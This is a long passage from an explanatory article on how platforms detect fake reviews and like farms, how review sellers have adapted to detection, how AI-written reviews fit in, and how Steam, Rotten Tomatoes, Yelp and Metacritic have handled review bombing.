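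The bound depends on how dense the honest part of the graph is. If a club of enthusiasts has reviewed all the same board games, it may score higher than the ring, in which case FRAUDAR will report the club instead. Hooi and colleagues acknowledge that a fraudulent block much less dense than the densest normal one will probably go undetected.

Researchers tested the detector FRAUDAR by adding 200 fake accounts and 200 fake products to a sample of Amazon data and simulating four kinds of attack. The attacks included reviewing popular products as camouflage and using existing accounts to imitate hijacking. When the fake accounts had reviewed at least 4% of the fake products, FRAUDAR scored above 0.95 in all four cases on the F-measure, which combines the share of flagged accounts that are fake with the share of fake accounts that are flagged. SPOKEN, an older detector, reached 0.9 only when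 the fake accounts had reviewed a larger share of the fake products and used no camouflage.

The researchers also ran FRAUDAR on a 2009 snapshot of Twitter, where it found 4,031 accounts that had made 68% of the possible follows to 4,313 others. They sampled accounts from both groups and mixed in unflagged accounts, so that the people labelling them couldn't tell which ones FRAUDAR had flagged. The labellers marked 57% of the sampled followers as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of unflagged accounts with similar numbers of followers. Among the sampled followers, 41% had posted advertisements for two services that sell followers, and almost none of the unflagged accounts had. This is good evidence that FRAUDAR found a real follower-buying scheme, but it doesn't show how many schemes FRAUDAR missed.

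### Testing the methods on known buyers

None of these three teams had a large set of confirmed paid reviews to test against. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues had something close in *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure* (2022), because the research assistants in the Facebook groups had seen the sellers of about 1,500 products asking for reviews. The researchers compared these products with the 2,714 competitors from the earlier study to find which information best separates the two sets.

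They tried to detect products rather than individual reviews, because the Facebook posts show which products were involved but not which of their reviews were fake. They drew a reviewer graph that links two products if they have a reviewer in common, and calculated four measures for each product:

- Degree is the number of reviewers that the product shares with others.
- The clustering coefficient is the share of the product's neighbours that are also linked to each other. If a kettle shares reviewers with a lamp, a charger and a yoga mat, and two of the three possible pairs among those also share reviewers, the kettle's coefficient is 2/3.
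- Eigenvector centrality is high when a product's neighbours are themselves well connected.
- PageRank is similar, but a neighbour counts for less if it has many neighbours of its own.

For comparison, the researchers also computed metadata features for each product, such as its average rating and the gaps between its reviews. The text features were the 1,000 most distinctive words in the reviews, and the image features measured how similar the photographs were to each other. They trained a standard classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the other 20%.

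| Information used | AUC | Accuracy | Buyers caught | Non-buyers cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer graph, four measures | 0.890 | 82.1% | 79.7% | 83.9% |
| Reviewer graph, best two measures | 0.879 | 81.2% | 78.7% | 83.2% |
| Metadata | 0.874 | 81.1% | 74.8% | 85.8% |
| Text | 0.857 | 77.0% | 55.9% | 92.9% |
| Images | 0.592 | 59.9% | 34.3% | 79.2% |
| Everything | 0.932 | 86.0% | 83.2% | 88.1% |

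AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen buyer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen non-buyer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. UCLA Anderson Review's *To Spot Fake Online Reviews, Target the Reviewers* reports that the method was 93% accurate, but that figure matches the full model's AUC. The model's accuracy was 86%.

The reviewer graph was the best single source, but it beat metadata only slightly, and the main argument for using it is that it is harder to fake. Two of its measures, the clustering coefficient and eigenvector centrality, did nearly as well as all four. Text caught only 56% of the sellers who bought fake reviews but wrongly flagged the fewest honest sellers, so a platform mainly concerned about false accusations might want to use it too.

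The known buyers did buy reviews, but the competitors were only presumed honest. Some competitors may have recruited reviewers in groups the assistants never saw, and a correct detection of such a seller would appear in the table as an error.

### Searching without known buyers

A platform may not know any buyers to train on, so the researchers also tried a method that doesn't need them. They took all the reviews in Amazon's Home & Kitchen category, about 11 million by 6.1 million people, covering 65,000 products. They used K-means clustering, which groups similar items, to sort the products into 20 groups by their metadata and position in the reviewer graph.

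They then used the classifier from the first test to estimate which products had bought fake reviews. Two of the 20 groups contained 3.4% of the products but about 70% of the suspected buyers. The classifier flagged 83% of the products in one of them. These two groups differed sharply from the rest only in their graph measures.

The result suggests that a platform could find suspicious clusters without ground truth and then investigate them. But the check was partly circular, because the clustering and the classifier used the same graph measures and no independent evidence confirmed that sellers had bought reviews for the flagged products.

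The full model is probably less likely to wrongly flag an ordinary product than one of the competitors in the first test, which the researchers had chosen to resemble the buyers. In the table, it wrongly flagged about 12% of these presumed non-buyers. At that rate, it would have flagged some 7,700 of the 65,000 products even if none had bought a review, but it flagged about 1,300.

### Why a small pool of reviewers gives sellers away

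A product such as a kettle normally gets its reviews from a pool of millions of shoppers who have little connection to each other, but a seller who buys reviews depends on the much smaller number of people who take part in that trade.

A rough calculation shows how much more often products share reviewers when their sellers recruit from the same group. Suppose two products have 50 reviewers each. If all 100 were picked at random from the 6.1 million people who reviewed something in Home & Kitchen, the expected number of shared reviewers would be 50 × 50 / 6,100,000, or about one for every 2,400 pairs of products. If both sellers recruited at random from one Facebook group of 16,000 members, the average size the researchers found, it would be about one for every six pairs. Real shoppers have tastes in common, so products with honest reviews share more reviewers than random picks would, but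 the difference is still likely to be large.

To hide the overlap, a seller would need reviewers who don't work for other sellers. Sellers want accounts with a history of reviews, and most reviewers receive only the free product, so few people would take part if they could do it only once. Sellers would have to keep finding new recruits and probably pay them more, whereas rewriting a review to sound natural costs almost nothing. He et al. therefore expect graph measures to remain useful for longer than text, although sellers have found some ways around them.

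The signal exists because many sellers share the same reviewers. A seller who used a private circle of friends for one product and never again would leave little trace in the graph. The calculation also suggests that overlap is harder to interpret in a small community, where honest people often review the same items by chance. This matters for AI annotation, where an employer assigns tasks to a limited workforce.

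He and colleagues advise platforms against automatically banning suspicious products, because a seller could then buy fake reviews for a rival's product to get it removed. They prefer the penalty proposed in the earlier study, ranking suspicious products lower in search results.

### Detecting rings from outside the platform

Platforms can see far more than the public reviewer graph. Amazon says its models analyse thousands of data points, including sign-in activity, review history and connections between accounts. It says it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024. Outsiders can't check how many of those were fake or how many fakes got through.

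In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, a working paper released in June, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) tried to detect groups of fake reviewers using only public data. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2022 study. The method looks for signs of coordinated recruitment, including suspicious bursts of reviews, and the team checked its results against campaigns observed independently in Facebook groups. It recovered 92.2% of known recruited reviewers. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts, 87 belonged to products that sellers had promoted in the groups. The other 13 were not necessarily mistakes, because their sellers may have recruited elsewhere.

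Overgoor and colleagues then applied the method to a large collection of Amazon reviews from 2023. They estimate that about one in eight five-star reviews labeled "Verified Purchase," and nearly one in five of all five-star reviews, are in structures that show strong evidence of coordinated recruitment. Earlier estimates of the share of fake reviews ranged from 4% to more than 30%, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

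The one-in-eight figure does not estimate how many reviews are fake, because a satisfied customer who happens to review a promoted product during a campaign could also fall inside a suspicious structure. The method finds 92.2% of recruited reviewers, but an estimate of fake reviews also depends heavily on how many ordinary reviewers it wrongly includes, which that figure doesn't measure. If only 3% of reviews came from recruits, a method that caught 92% of those and wrongly included 10% of the rest would put one review in eight inside a suspicious structure. The 87 correct products among the top 100 bursts are reassuring about the most obvious cases, but they are little evidence about the millions of reviews further down the ranking.

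The two estimates are also a little odd together. If one in eight verified five-star reviews belongs to a coordinated structure but nearly one in five of all five-star reviews does, the share must be even higher among unverified reviews. Reviews by the Facebook recruits are normally verified, so the method may also be detecting other kinds of coordination, or honest reviews that look coordinated.

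## How have review sellers adapted to detection?

Over the past decade, review sellers have copied the signs of an honest customer that were easy to copy and mostly left the harder ones alone. Journalists and researchers usually recorded a tactic some time after sellers adopted it, so each date is the latest the tactic could have begun.

### Real customers replace bots

The first filters looked for signs of automation and caught many of the short reviews that bots and hired crowdworkers wrote, often in bursts. Sellers then turned to people who already shopped on Amazon. *The Fault in the Stars* (Oak and Shafiq, 2021) describes reviewers with ordinary purchase histories who post an occasional false review for a free product. Their accounts show no sign of automation because a person runs them.

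Sellers also began asking for reviews unlike the ones filters caught. This is why He and colleagues saw recruiters request long reviews with photographs in 2019 and 2020. One reviewer told Oak and Shafiq that an agent had offered $5 extra for more than 200 words and another $5 for a picture or video.

Sellers made fake reviews longer to look honest, but length may now be a warning sign. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, sampled 1,000 reviews from Amazon's Home & Kitchen category and found that they averaged 30 words, with only a tenth longer than 60. A study by He and colleagues found that the reviews Amazon deleted were longer than the ones it kept.

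The "Verified Purchase" label was harder to get, because it required a real sale. In October 2016, Amazon also banned third parties from arranging free or heavily discounted products in return for reviews. In May 2018, the journalist Nicole Nguyen reported for BuzzFeed News that the ban had driven the practice underground. By then Amazon required American reviewers to have spent at least $50 on the site with a valid credit card. Paid reviewers met that rule by shopping on their own accounts with their own cards. A man whom Nguyen calls Jake, who didn't own an iPhone, gave an iPhone case five stars and then got his $10 back plus $3.

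The ban also removed a useful clue. Disclosing a free product now meant admitting to a breach of the rules, so paid reviews stopped carrying disclosures.

The label does little to stop attacks on rivals. Nguyen found a Reddit post offering $5 for a one-star review of a product, with no purchase needed. Within a week, 27 people bid for this kind of work.

### Acting like a shopper

Agents, the middlemen who find reviewers for sellers, give buyers search terms because even a real purchase can look suspicious if dozens of buyers reach the product page through the same outside link. Oak and Shafiq collected an unusually full set of these instructions by posing as buyers on Facebook. Eight agents sent them spreadsheets listing about 1,600 products. They then surveyed 38 agents and 36 reviewers.

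Some agents give buyers very precise instructions. One asks them to spend at least a minute browsing similar products and at least 15 seconds on the checkout page. Agents also blur the brand name in the product photograph, so the buyer has to find the item as someone who doesn't know the brand would.

| Tactic | Agents who mentioned it (of 38) | Reviewers who mentioned it (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Add photographs or videos | 13 | 12 |
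| Give some other products one or two stars | 13 | 11 |
| Mark reviews as helpful and ask questions | 12 | 8 |
| Find the product by keyword | 11 | 10 |
| Wait 10 to 15 days before reviewing | 11 | 4 |
| Save similar products to lists or the basket | 8 | 9 |
| Write at least 300 words | 8 | 1 |
| Avoid gift cards and coupons | 6 | 2 |
| Avoid buying again from the same seller | 3 | 2 |

The counts come from people's own descriptions, so others may use a tactic without mentioning it. The agents were also partly guessing about how detection works. One claimed that Amazon runs two programs, one that checks wording and another that checks timing and search behaviour, which outsiders can't confirm. Sellers lose nothing if a guess is wrong, because the reviewer is the one who spends the extra time.

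Oak and Shafiq tested whether reviews still revealed which products had bought reviews. They compared the 1,600 products with 1,600 similar ones that Amazon sells itself, using 36 measures such as length, punctuation, sentiment and photographs. Their best classifier was right 82% of the time and wrongly flagged about one in five of the products without bought reviews. If one product in twenty on a site had bought reviews, those error rates would mean that about four in five of the flagged products had none. Amazon has much more data than Oak and Shafiq did, so its detectors should do better.

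Some of the precautions may create new patterns. Most shoppers are happy to use a discount, and Amazon applies a gift card balance automatically, so a buyer has to untick a box to avoid using it. Oak and Shafiq suggest that platforms watch for buyers who keep turning down discounts, or who post every review at the same interval after delivery. An agent could drop either precaution as soon as Amazon started checking for it.

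### Borrowed reputations

Agents also examine the reviewer's account, because they expect Amazon to do so. They are wary of an "easy rater", someone who has given many five-star reviews and no middling ones. Of the agents Oak and Shafiq surveyed, 31 strongly preferred reviewers who subscribe to Amazon Prime, and 24 said that when Amazon removed some of a product's reviews, the removed ones all came from accounts without Prime. Amazon has not confirmed this.

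Reviewers also make their own records look genuine. Eleven said they had given bad reviews to products they had bought for themselves, even when the products were good. This harms sellers who have nothing to do with the fake review trade.

A fraudster who lacks an established account can steal or buy one. Some Facebook Likes came from hijacked accounts, and *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2017) reports that like farms, the businesses that sell Likes, also pay real users to like things. Aged accounts, opened years ago and kept in ordinary use, are valuable because they are already established. The Amazon brokers have less need to steal accounts, because the owners of good ones volunteer in return for a free product.

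Sellers can also use one product's good reviews to sell another, a tactic called review hijacking. They attach the new product to the old listing, for example by registering it as another size or flavour, or by replacing the old title and photographs. Shoppers may then find reviews of a phone charger on a page selling a blender. The US Federal Trade Commission brought its first case over the tactic in 2023, against the vitamin company Bountiful. Every review on a hijacked page may be honest, and every reviewer independent, so a search for lockstep behaviour will find nothing. Comparing the text of the old reviews with the product now on sale is more promising, though it works poorly when the two products are similar.

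### Replacing what the platforms remove

Recruiters replaced the groups that Facebook deleted and also spread to other services. Nguyen reported that two groups with 69,000 and 60,000 members had closed while more than a hundred others remained, and she found recruiters on Slack and Discord too. The agents Oak and Shafiq studied also used Telegram, and they spelled "review" with asterisks in the middle to get past Facebook's keyword checks. Three-quarters of the reviewers had first learned of the trade through targeted advertisements on Facebook. Most of the groups that Oak and Shafiq found on Facebook disappeared after an Amazon lawsuit.

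Sellers replace deleted reviews by running new campaigns. Oak and Shafiq checked 1,600 products every week for six weeks. Nearly half lost no reviews, and Amazon removed only 20 products. At least 32 products lost reviews and then recovered through a new campaign, and another 29 went through repeated rounds of deletion and replacement. Amazon often takes longer than six weeks to delete a review, so a longer study would probably have found more removals.

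In March 2021, a server in China with no password accidentally exposed some of the trade's own records. Researchers at SafetyDetectives, a site that reviews antivirus software, found it on 1 March, and someone secured it five days later, according to Computer Weekly's *Scammers accidentally reveal fake Amazon review data*. The researchers' own account, reprinted in eSeller365's *Amazon Fake Reviews Scam Exposed in Data Breach*, puts the total at 13,124,962 records of messages between sellers and people willing to write fake reviews. The server also held sellers' WhatsApp and Telegram numbers, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, along with reviewers' PayPal details and Amazon profiles.

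Michael Behr of the news site Digit reported that the data included about 75,000 Amazon accounts and more than 230,000 Gmail addresses. After allowing for duplicates and other email services, the researchers estimated that 200,000 to 250,000 people were involved. The 13 million figure counts records, and a single deal could generate many, so it is a poor guide to the number of reviews. An email address also doesn't prove that its owner posted anything, so the number of Amazon accounts gives a more cautious estimate of how many people could have written reviews.

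Other evidence points to large, organised businesses. The British consumer group Which? found websites selling Amazon reviews in bulk, including one with tens of thousands of reviewers, according to FOX6's *Massive database of fake Amazon reviews exposed*. The agents in Oak and Shafiq's survey lived in Pakistan and Bangladesh and worked in teams of 10 to 200 under an administrator who dealt with the sellers, all in China. They had training slides, video tutorials and a leaderboard with bonuses for the top recruiters. An operation that size has to keep records, which investigators need. A platform that matched the leaked profiles against its own accounts could obtain some of the ground truth that researchers have lacked.

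### Slow like farms

CopyCatch's time windows gave like farms a reason to slow down. In March 2014, Ikram and colleagues set up 13 empty Facebook Pages as honeypots, or bait that honest users have no reason to like. Each was called "Virtual Electricity" and carried a note asking people not to like it. The researchers promoted five Pages through Facebook advertising and paid four like farms to promote the other eight. The farms never delivered two of the orders.

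Three farms delivered their Likes in bursts. AuthenticLikes, for example, supplied more than 700 within four hours. The fourth, BoostLikes, charged $190 for a promised thousand Likes from American users, twice as much as its nearest competitor. It delivered 621 at a steady pace over about two weeks. Its accounts had liked a median of 63 Pages, compared with 34 for ordinary users and between 1,200 and 1,800 for the other farms' accounts.

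A month later, Facebook had closed one of the BoostLikes accounts, compared with 9, 20 and 44 from the other farms. This is direct evidence that the slow farm avoided Facebook's live detection, although it comes from a single order. But even the fast farms each lost fewer than 3% of the accounts they had supplied.

Ikram and colleagues also mixed the farms' accounts with ordinary ones and used a clustering algorithm to split them into two groups by the Pages they liked. For the fast farms, 86% to 98% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the farm. For BoostLikes the figure was only 47%, because the algorithm also flagged 588 of the 606 ordinary accounts. Many accounts of both kinds liked very popular Pages, such as those for *Fast & Furious* and SpongeBob SquarePants.

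The researchers present this as a weakness in Facebook's tools, but they tested a similar algorithm on their own data, which lacked the detailed timing information that CopyCatch uses. The result therefore can't show how well CopyCatch would have done. FRAUDAR gives popular items low weights, which should make this kind of camouflage less effective.

Going slowly didn't hide the connections between BoostLikes accounts. On average, each was linked to 18 others from the same farm, directly or through a mutual friend, compared with fewer than five at the other farms. Ikram and colleagues also built a classifier based on what the accounts posted. Farm accounts wrote shorter posts, used a smaller vocabulary and shared more of other people's material. At least 99% of the accounts the classifier flagged were farm accounts, and it caught at least 93% of the farm accounts. But those posts date from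 before language models could easily fill an account with varied, fluent writing.

### Reviews written by language models

Meng and colleagues tested whether readers can still recognise fake reviews by their style. They took 25 Amazon reviews and had ChatGPT's o1 model write another 25, with instructions to vary the length, sound casual and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. They asked 300 UK adults, chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity, to say which were real. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, and language models did no better. People tended to doubt positive reviews, while the models tended to label most reviews as real.

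The test used only 50 reviews, and the researchers assumed that all the Amazon reviews were honest. Sellers may have paid for some of them, which would make the two sets harder to tell apart. Meng and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Salminen and colleagues in which a specially trained model detected AI-written reviews that people missed. Other researchers have found that such detectors can fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown.

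Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of reviews that AI writes. Tripadvisor (2025) reported removing 214,000 AI-generated reviews in 2024, about 0.7% of the 31.1 million submitted that year (10 Minutes News for Hoteliers, 2025). That figure leaves out the AI-written reviews that Tripadvisor missed, and it includes many that weren't fake. Becky Foley, Tripadvisor's head of trust and safety, told CNBC that most AI-written reviews come from ordinary travellers polishing their prose. Tripadvisor linked more of its removals, 360,000, to businesses rewarding their staff for positive reviews.

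Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for indirect evidence on Trustpilot, a site where customers review companies. They compared reviews from the week before and the week after each of ten dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI cut its prices or released a new model. Their comparison group was verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction and which should therefore be harder to fake. After these dates, the average unverified rating fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones, and the one-star share rose by about a third of a percentage point. The change was associated with new models, not price cuts.

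Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies are using AI to attack their competitors. That is plausible, and cheap attacks through unverified reviews were already on sale when Nguyen was reporting. But better models also make it easier for honest customers to write complaints, and the study cannot identify individual reviews as AI-written. The length of reviews and their similarity to one another did not change measurably. Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake, so the data may omit many AI-written reviews that praise a company.

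At least on Amazon, detection based on which accounts review which products should hold up better against AI-written reviews than detection based on the text. A language model cannot supply a real customer's credit card, delivery address or purchase history, and more polished writing does not hide overlaps between accounts. Nguyen found that the accounts "Brian" and "Sharon" had both praised a toilet spray, a shelf bracket and a brand of boric acid suppositories, all of which sellers had advertised on the same Discord server.

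Reviewers can't easily avoid this. Some agents tell them not to buy from the same seller twice within two months, but constantly moving to new sellers links more sellers' products together in the reviewer graph. One reviewer told Oak and Shafiq that after they bought a vacuum cleaner through an agent, the agent offered them more products. Amazon was already recommending one of these as something that people with similar purchases had bought.

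The claim that the network signal still works is an inference from how the trade operates, since none of these studies tested it on a campaign known to have used language models. The signal is probably weaker on sites that accept reviews without a purchase, where one person with the right software could run many accounts and keep them from reviewing the same businesses. As AI systems get better at browsing, they could also imitate the shopping behaviour that review agents now ask people to perform. The main remaining difficulty would be obtaining enough separate accounts that the platform trusts.

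## What happens when a real crowd attacks a score?

A seller who pays for reviews has to recruit people privately and teach them how to avoid notice. Someone who can rouse a crowd needs neither money nor much secrecy. A YouTuber can ask for votes in a public video, and viewers who agree will vote from their own long-standing accounts and say openly why. Platforms can easily notice the surge, but deciding whether those votes should count is much harder.

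### From a grievance to a score

The YouTuber Nux Taku urged his subscribers to raise the MyAnimeList score of the anime series *Interspecies Reviewers* in protest against the streaming service Funimation, which had dropped the series five days earlier. Within 24 hours they had lifted its average to 9.13 out of 10, although the score was meant to show other people how good the series was.

Most review bombs push a score down, and many have no clear organiser. When the plot of the video game *The Last of Us Part II* leaked in April 2020, some fans hated the story and others objected to its "social justice" content. Within two days of the game's release that June, Metacritic, a site that publishes both critics' and users' scores, had almost 30,000 user ratings averaging 3.5 out of 10. *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings* (2021) reports that the score settled around 5.7 after 40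 days and about 65,000 reviews, compared with an average user score on the site of about 7.

The early burst of low ratings pulled down the game's lifetime average. If 65,000 ratings average 5.7 and the first 30,000 averaged 3.5, the other 35,000 must have averaged about 7.6. Later raters liked the game slightly more than users like most games, but its overall score stayed well below normal. The 7.6 is approximate because Metacritic may have deleted some early ratings, and some later ones probably came from fans giving tens to offset the ones.

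Steam, the leading online shop for PC games, asks players whether they recommend a game and shows the share who do. *Slay the Spire 2*, released there in March 2026, had Steam's highest rating until two unpopular updates brought it down to "Mixed". Players then noticed in the credits that the studio had hired Anita Sarkeesian, a critic of how games portray women, as a consultant. *Steam Best-Selling Game Review Bombed by PC Gamers* (2026) reports that 65% of the 51,859 reviews from the previous 30 days were negative, or about 33,700. No one can tell from that total how many of those reviewers disliked the updates and how many disliked Sarkeesian.

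### False, off-topic or unrepresentative

A crowd can distort a score in three ways, which call for different remedies. People can submit false judgments, stating opinions they don't hold or describing experiences they never had. They can submit off-topic judgments, which are sincere but concern something the score isn't meant to measure, such as Funimation's choice of programmes. The sample can also be skewed, so that the people who gave judgments differ from the people the score is supposed to represent, even if every judgment is honest and relevant.

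Skew in who writes reviews can ruin a score on its own. Suppose 10,000 people own a game and 80% of them like it. If one owner in 20 writes a review, whatever their opinion, there will be 400 positive reviews and 100 negative ones, and the score will be 80%. Now suppose an angry video raises the review rate to one in four, but only among owners who dislike the game. There will be 500 negative reviews, and the score will drop to 44%, even though nobody has lied, gone off topic or changed their mind.

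Platforms also skew their own review samples. In October 2019, Steam began prompting players to write a review after about three hours of play. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses 21.6 million reviews of 315 games to compare players just past that point with players just short of it. After the change, the first group left 4.25 times as many reviews as the second, and its share of positive reviews rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the second's.

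The additional reviews also made scores slower to reflect bad news. Chen and colleagues used reviews written in the first two hours of play as a separate sign that opinion of a game was worsening. Before the change, a label with fixed cut-offs, based on reviews by players just past three hours, responded to 42% of these downturns. Afterwards it responded to only 12%, while the figure for players just short of three hours hardly changed. A platform that collects more reviews to dilute the angry ones may therefore also dilute useful warnings, although the score still fell when something went wrong that the developers acknowledged.

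A single review bomb can contain all three problems, and a review's wording does not always show which one it is. *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (2024), a study that uses software to classify reviews by their text, gives examples of both bombing and ordinary bad reviews. One bomber writes that he is only there to help lower the score. Another gives a low score hoping the publisher will realise nobody likes its copy protection. Both are trying to move the score, but the second may also be an unhappy customer with a relevant complaint.

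### What the platforms did

Valve, which runs Steam, first tried giving shoppers more information. In September 2017, it added a histogram of positive and negative reviews over time to every game's page, and a notice when negative reviews surged. GamesBeat saw such a notice on the page for *Firewatch*, covering 11 to 16 September. The game's developer had just used a copyright claim against the YouTuber PewDiePie after he used a racial slur during a livestream.

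Valve's Alden Kroll explained the decision in a post covered by PC Gamer's *Valve aims to combat Steam review bombing with new 'histogram' charts*. He accepted that review bombers were using reviews as intended, to tell other people not to buy a game, but said their complaints were often about things outside the game. *Steam considers preventing review bombs, adds graphs instead* (Wawro, 2017) reports that Valve had considered removing the score or locking a game's reviews during a surge, but did not want to stop players from speaking.

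The histogram helps only shoppers who look at it and then read some reviews from the period. PC Gamer doubted that many would do so, and added that the red bar on the chart would be a permanent trophy for the people who had caused it (*Steam's review bombing graph may only encourage review bombing*, 2017).

In March 2019, Valve started changing the scores themselves. Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores* reprints its statement in full, and the procedure goes like this:

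1. Software watches every game for unusual review activity, without trying to work out the cause.
2. Valve employees investigate by looking through reviews and discussions.
3. If they decide that the surge is about something unrelated to whether future buyers will be happy with the game, they mark the period and tell the developer.
4. Steam leaves every review from that period out of the score, including honest ones about the game, because the staff can't read them all.

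The reviews stay on the page, and users can change a setting to include them in the scores they see. Valve had run the software over all of Steam's history and found that only a few of the unusual periods it flagged were off-topic review bombs. A burst detector on its own would therefore have removed mostly other reviews, such as reactions to a bad update. Valve said it stepped in 44 times in 2019.

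This remedy applies one ruling to everyone who posted in the same week, whatever their complaint. For *Slay the Spire 2*, dropping the whole period would remove complaints about Sarkeesian along with complaints about the updates. Valve's rules are more lenient for single reviews than for surges. Steamworks' *User Reviews*, Valve's guidance for developers, describes reviews about a company's business practices as "valid feedback". If a moderator marks one review as off-topic, fewer people will see it, but it still counts towards the score. A complaint that counts when a few people make it can therefore be excluded when thousands do.

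The film review site Rotten Tomatoes tries to check whether people rating a film have seen it. In early 2019, while users were attacking *Captain Marvel* before its release, the site stopped taking audience comments on unreleased films. It said that unconstructive comments had been increasing and that some were close to trolling. When the film opened that March, it received more than 58,000 ratings within hours, more than *Avengers: Infinity War* had received during its entire run in cinemas. In May, the site introduced verified ratings, which it said were meant to make the audience score more trustworthy. Its main audience score now counts only ratings from people whose ticket purchase it can confirm.

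Verifying ticket purchases works well against false reviews by people who haven't seen the film. But a ticket holder can still rate a film based on an actor's politics, and people who buy tickets online through a participating company may differ from the rest of the audience. Verification would also do little on Steam, where the score already counts only reviews by people who bought the game there and played it, so most review bombers are verified customers.

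When a business is in the news, Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, may put an alert on its page and temporarily stop everyone from posting while staff check whether recent reviews describe real visits. It does this because it wants reviews to come from first-hand experience, whatever anyone thinks of the news. In 2016, after police named a suspect in the bombings in New York and New Jersey, strangers posted reviews of his family's restaurant, many joking that the chicken was "the bomb". Yelp removed those not based on a visit. The policy works well in such cases, since few out-of-state reviewers have eaten at the restaurant. It works less well when the news is about how a restaurant treats its customers, because some of the angriest reviewers will be customers.

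Metacritic responded to the ratings of *The Last of Us Part II* by making users wait 36 hours after a game's release before reviewing it. Other companies hide ratings. Moro and Birt note in *Review bombing a dirty practice but research shows games do benefit* that YouTube no longer shows how many people disliked a video.

### Do scores recover?

Kroll wrote that Valve had compared the weekly balance of new reviews before and after review bombs and found that it generally recovered, in some cases completely. Valve therefore called the bombs temporary distortions. Valve also found little connection between whether a score recovered and whether the developer had given in to the complaint.

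The lifetime score can take much longer to recover than the balance of new reviews, though. If an older game with 1,000 reviews, 90% of them positive, receives 500 negative ones in a week, its score falls to 60%. Even if 90% of later reviews are positive, the game needs 3,000 new reviews to get back to 80%, three times as many as it had before the attack. An old game might take years to collect that many, while a new hit might do it in a month. The developer Megan Fox made this objection when the histograms appeared, and the 2019 policy resolves the problem only for review bombs that Valve rules off-topic.

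There is less agreement about sales. Valve tells developers on Steamworks that it has seen no correlation between review bombs and purchasing. But it also says it is less likely to feature a game whose share of positive reviews falls below 40%, and in a July 2026 survey of Steam users by the analysis firm GameDiscoverCo, 40.5% said they always check reviews before buying. An unreviewed personal analysis, *review bombing effect*, predicted player numbers for 200 popular games from their earlier history and compared the predictions with the actual numbers after a review bomb. It found strong evidence of a short-term drop and weaker evidence of a lasting one. The drop may have come from whatever angered the players, since a bad update drives people away with or without a review bomb.

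### How one false vote changes honest ones

A planted vote can also influence people who have nothing to do with the attack. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this with a randomised experiment on a social news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they gave some of 101,281 new comments one false up-vote or down-vote as soon as they appeared, and left the others alone. Because they chose the comments at random, the groups should have been equally good on average, so later differences must have come from the planted vote.

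The first person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the first person to see an untouched comment. The advantage grew as more people voted, and the final ratings of these comments were 25% higher on average. False down-votes did much less lasting damage, because other users tended to correct them with up-votes. The site did not sort comments by score, so the false up-votes changed people's judgments, not the comments' positions on the page.

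The experiment covers one site and short comments, and a single vote surely matters less to a game with 50,000 reviews. But there is some evidence of similar influence on Steam. *Social Influence in Online Reviews* (Di Lizia, 2024) studied a 2019 change that made earlier ratings less visible to reviewers and found that people's ratings depend on the average rating. *Hijacking online reviews* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) simulated a single malicious reviewer who exploits users' habit of choosing what to rate partly by its displayed average. It concluded that resistance to such an attack depends partly on how many reviews there are and how much users differ in their response to the average.

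On this evidence, secretly raising a score early may have a longer-lasting effect than attacking it, because people tend to go along with praise and correct unfair criticism. Users in the experiment didn't know that anyone had planted a vote, and an open campaign to raise a score can backfire. In 2014, the actor Kirk Cameron publicly asked fans to praise his film *Saving Christmas* on Rotten Tomatoes. The request attracted many hostile reviewers, and the film ended up with one of the lowest user ratings on both that site and the film database IMDb.

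### Attack or protest?

Valve says a game's score should represent how likely a future buyer is to be happy with it. A name in the credits is unlikely to make someone enjoy a card game less, so by this standard the protest against Sarkeesian makes the score less accurate. Such campaigns can also be cruel to small studios. HotHardware's *Steam Under Fire As Game Devs Report Rising Hate Speech* describes a Steam account that directs its followers at games whose developers mocked the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk.

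Players who defend review bombing say it is one of the few ways customers can make a publisher listen. In May 2024, players review-bombed *Helldivers 2* over a requirement to link their Steam accounts to a PlayStation account, and within days the link became optional. PC Gamer's *Steam review bombing is gaming's most powerful method of protest* (2024) argues that players would not bother protesting somewhere less visible, because "review bombs only matter because reviews matter". Valve withdrew paid add-ons for *Skyrim* in 2015 after customers attacked the game's score. Both complaints were about what buyers would get for their money.

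Much of the dispute is about what counts as part of the product. After "long debates", Valve decided that complaints about copy protection and licence terms were off-topic, on the grounds that the typical player doesn't care much about them. That ruling looks weak for a game like *Spore*, whose buyers protested on Amazon in 2008 that they could install it only three times, a limit on the product they had paid for. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve to remove "off topic" review bombs from Steam user scores* remarked at the time of Valve's decision that everything would depend on how Valve defined "off topic".

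Valve's evidence that most review bombs are distortions also has a gap, because the people who buy a game after a bomb are those it did not put off. A player who hates copy protection may read the complaints and buy something else, leaving buyers who are as happy as earlier ones even if the complaints were fair and useful.

Valve is also not a neutral judge. It earns money from the games it sells, and some review bombs have concerned its own business, including one against its game *Dota 2* by fans angry that it had not made another *Half-Life*. After Notre-Dame burned in 2019, Valve's software flagged a wave of praise for *Assassin's Creed Unity*, which contains a detailed model of the cathedral. Valve kept those reviews in the score, and removing them would have lowered it by only 1.3 percent, according to PC Gamer's *Valve won't count Assassin's Creed Unity's 'reverse review bombing' against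 it*. Game Informer's *Valve was not sure what to do about positive review bombing* (2019) reports that Valve thought the fire might have made the game more valuable to players. By that reasoning, events outside a game can presumably also make it less valuable.

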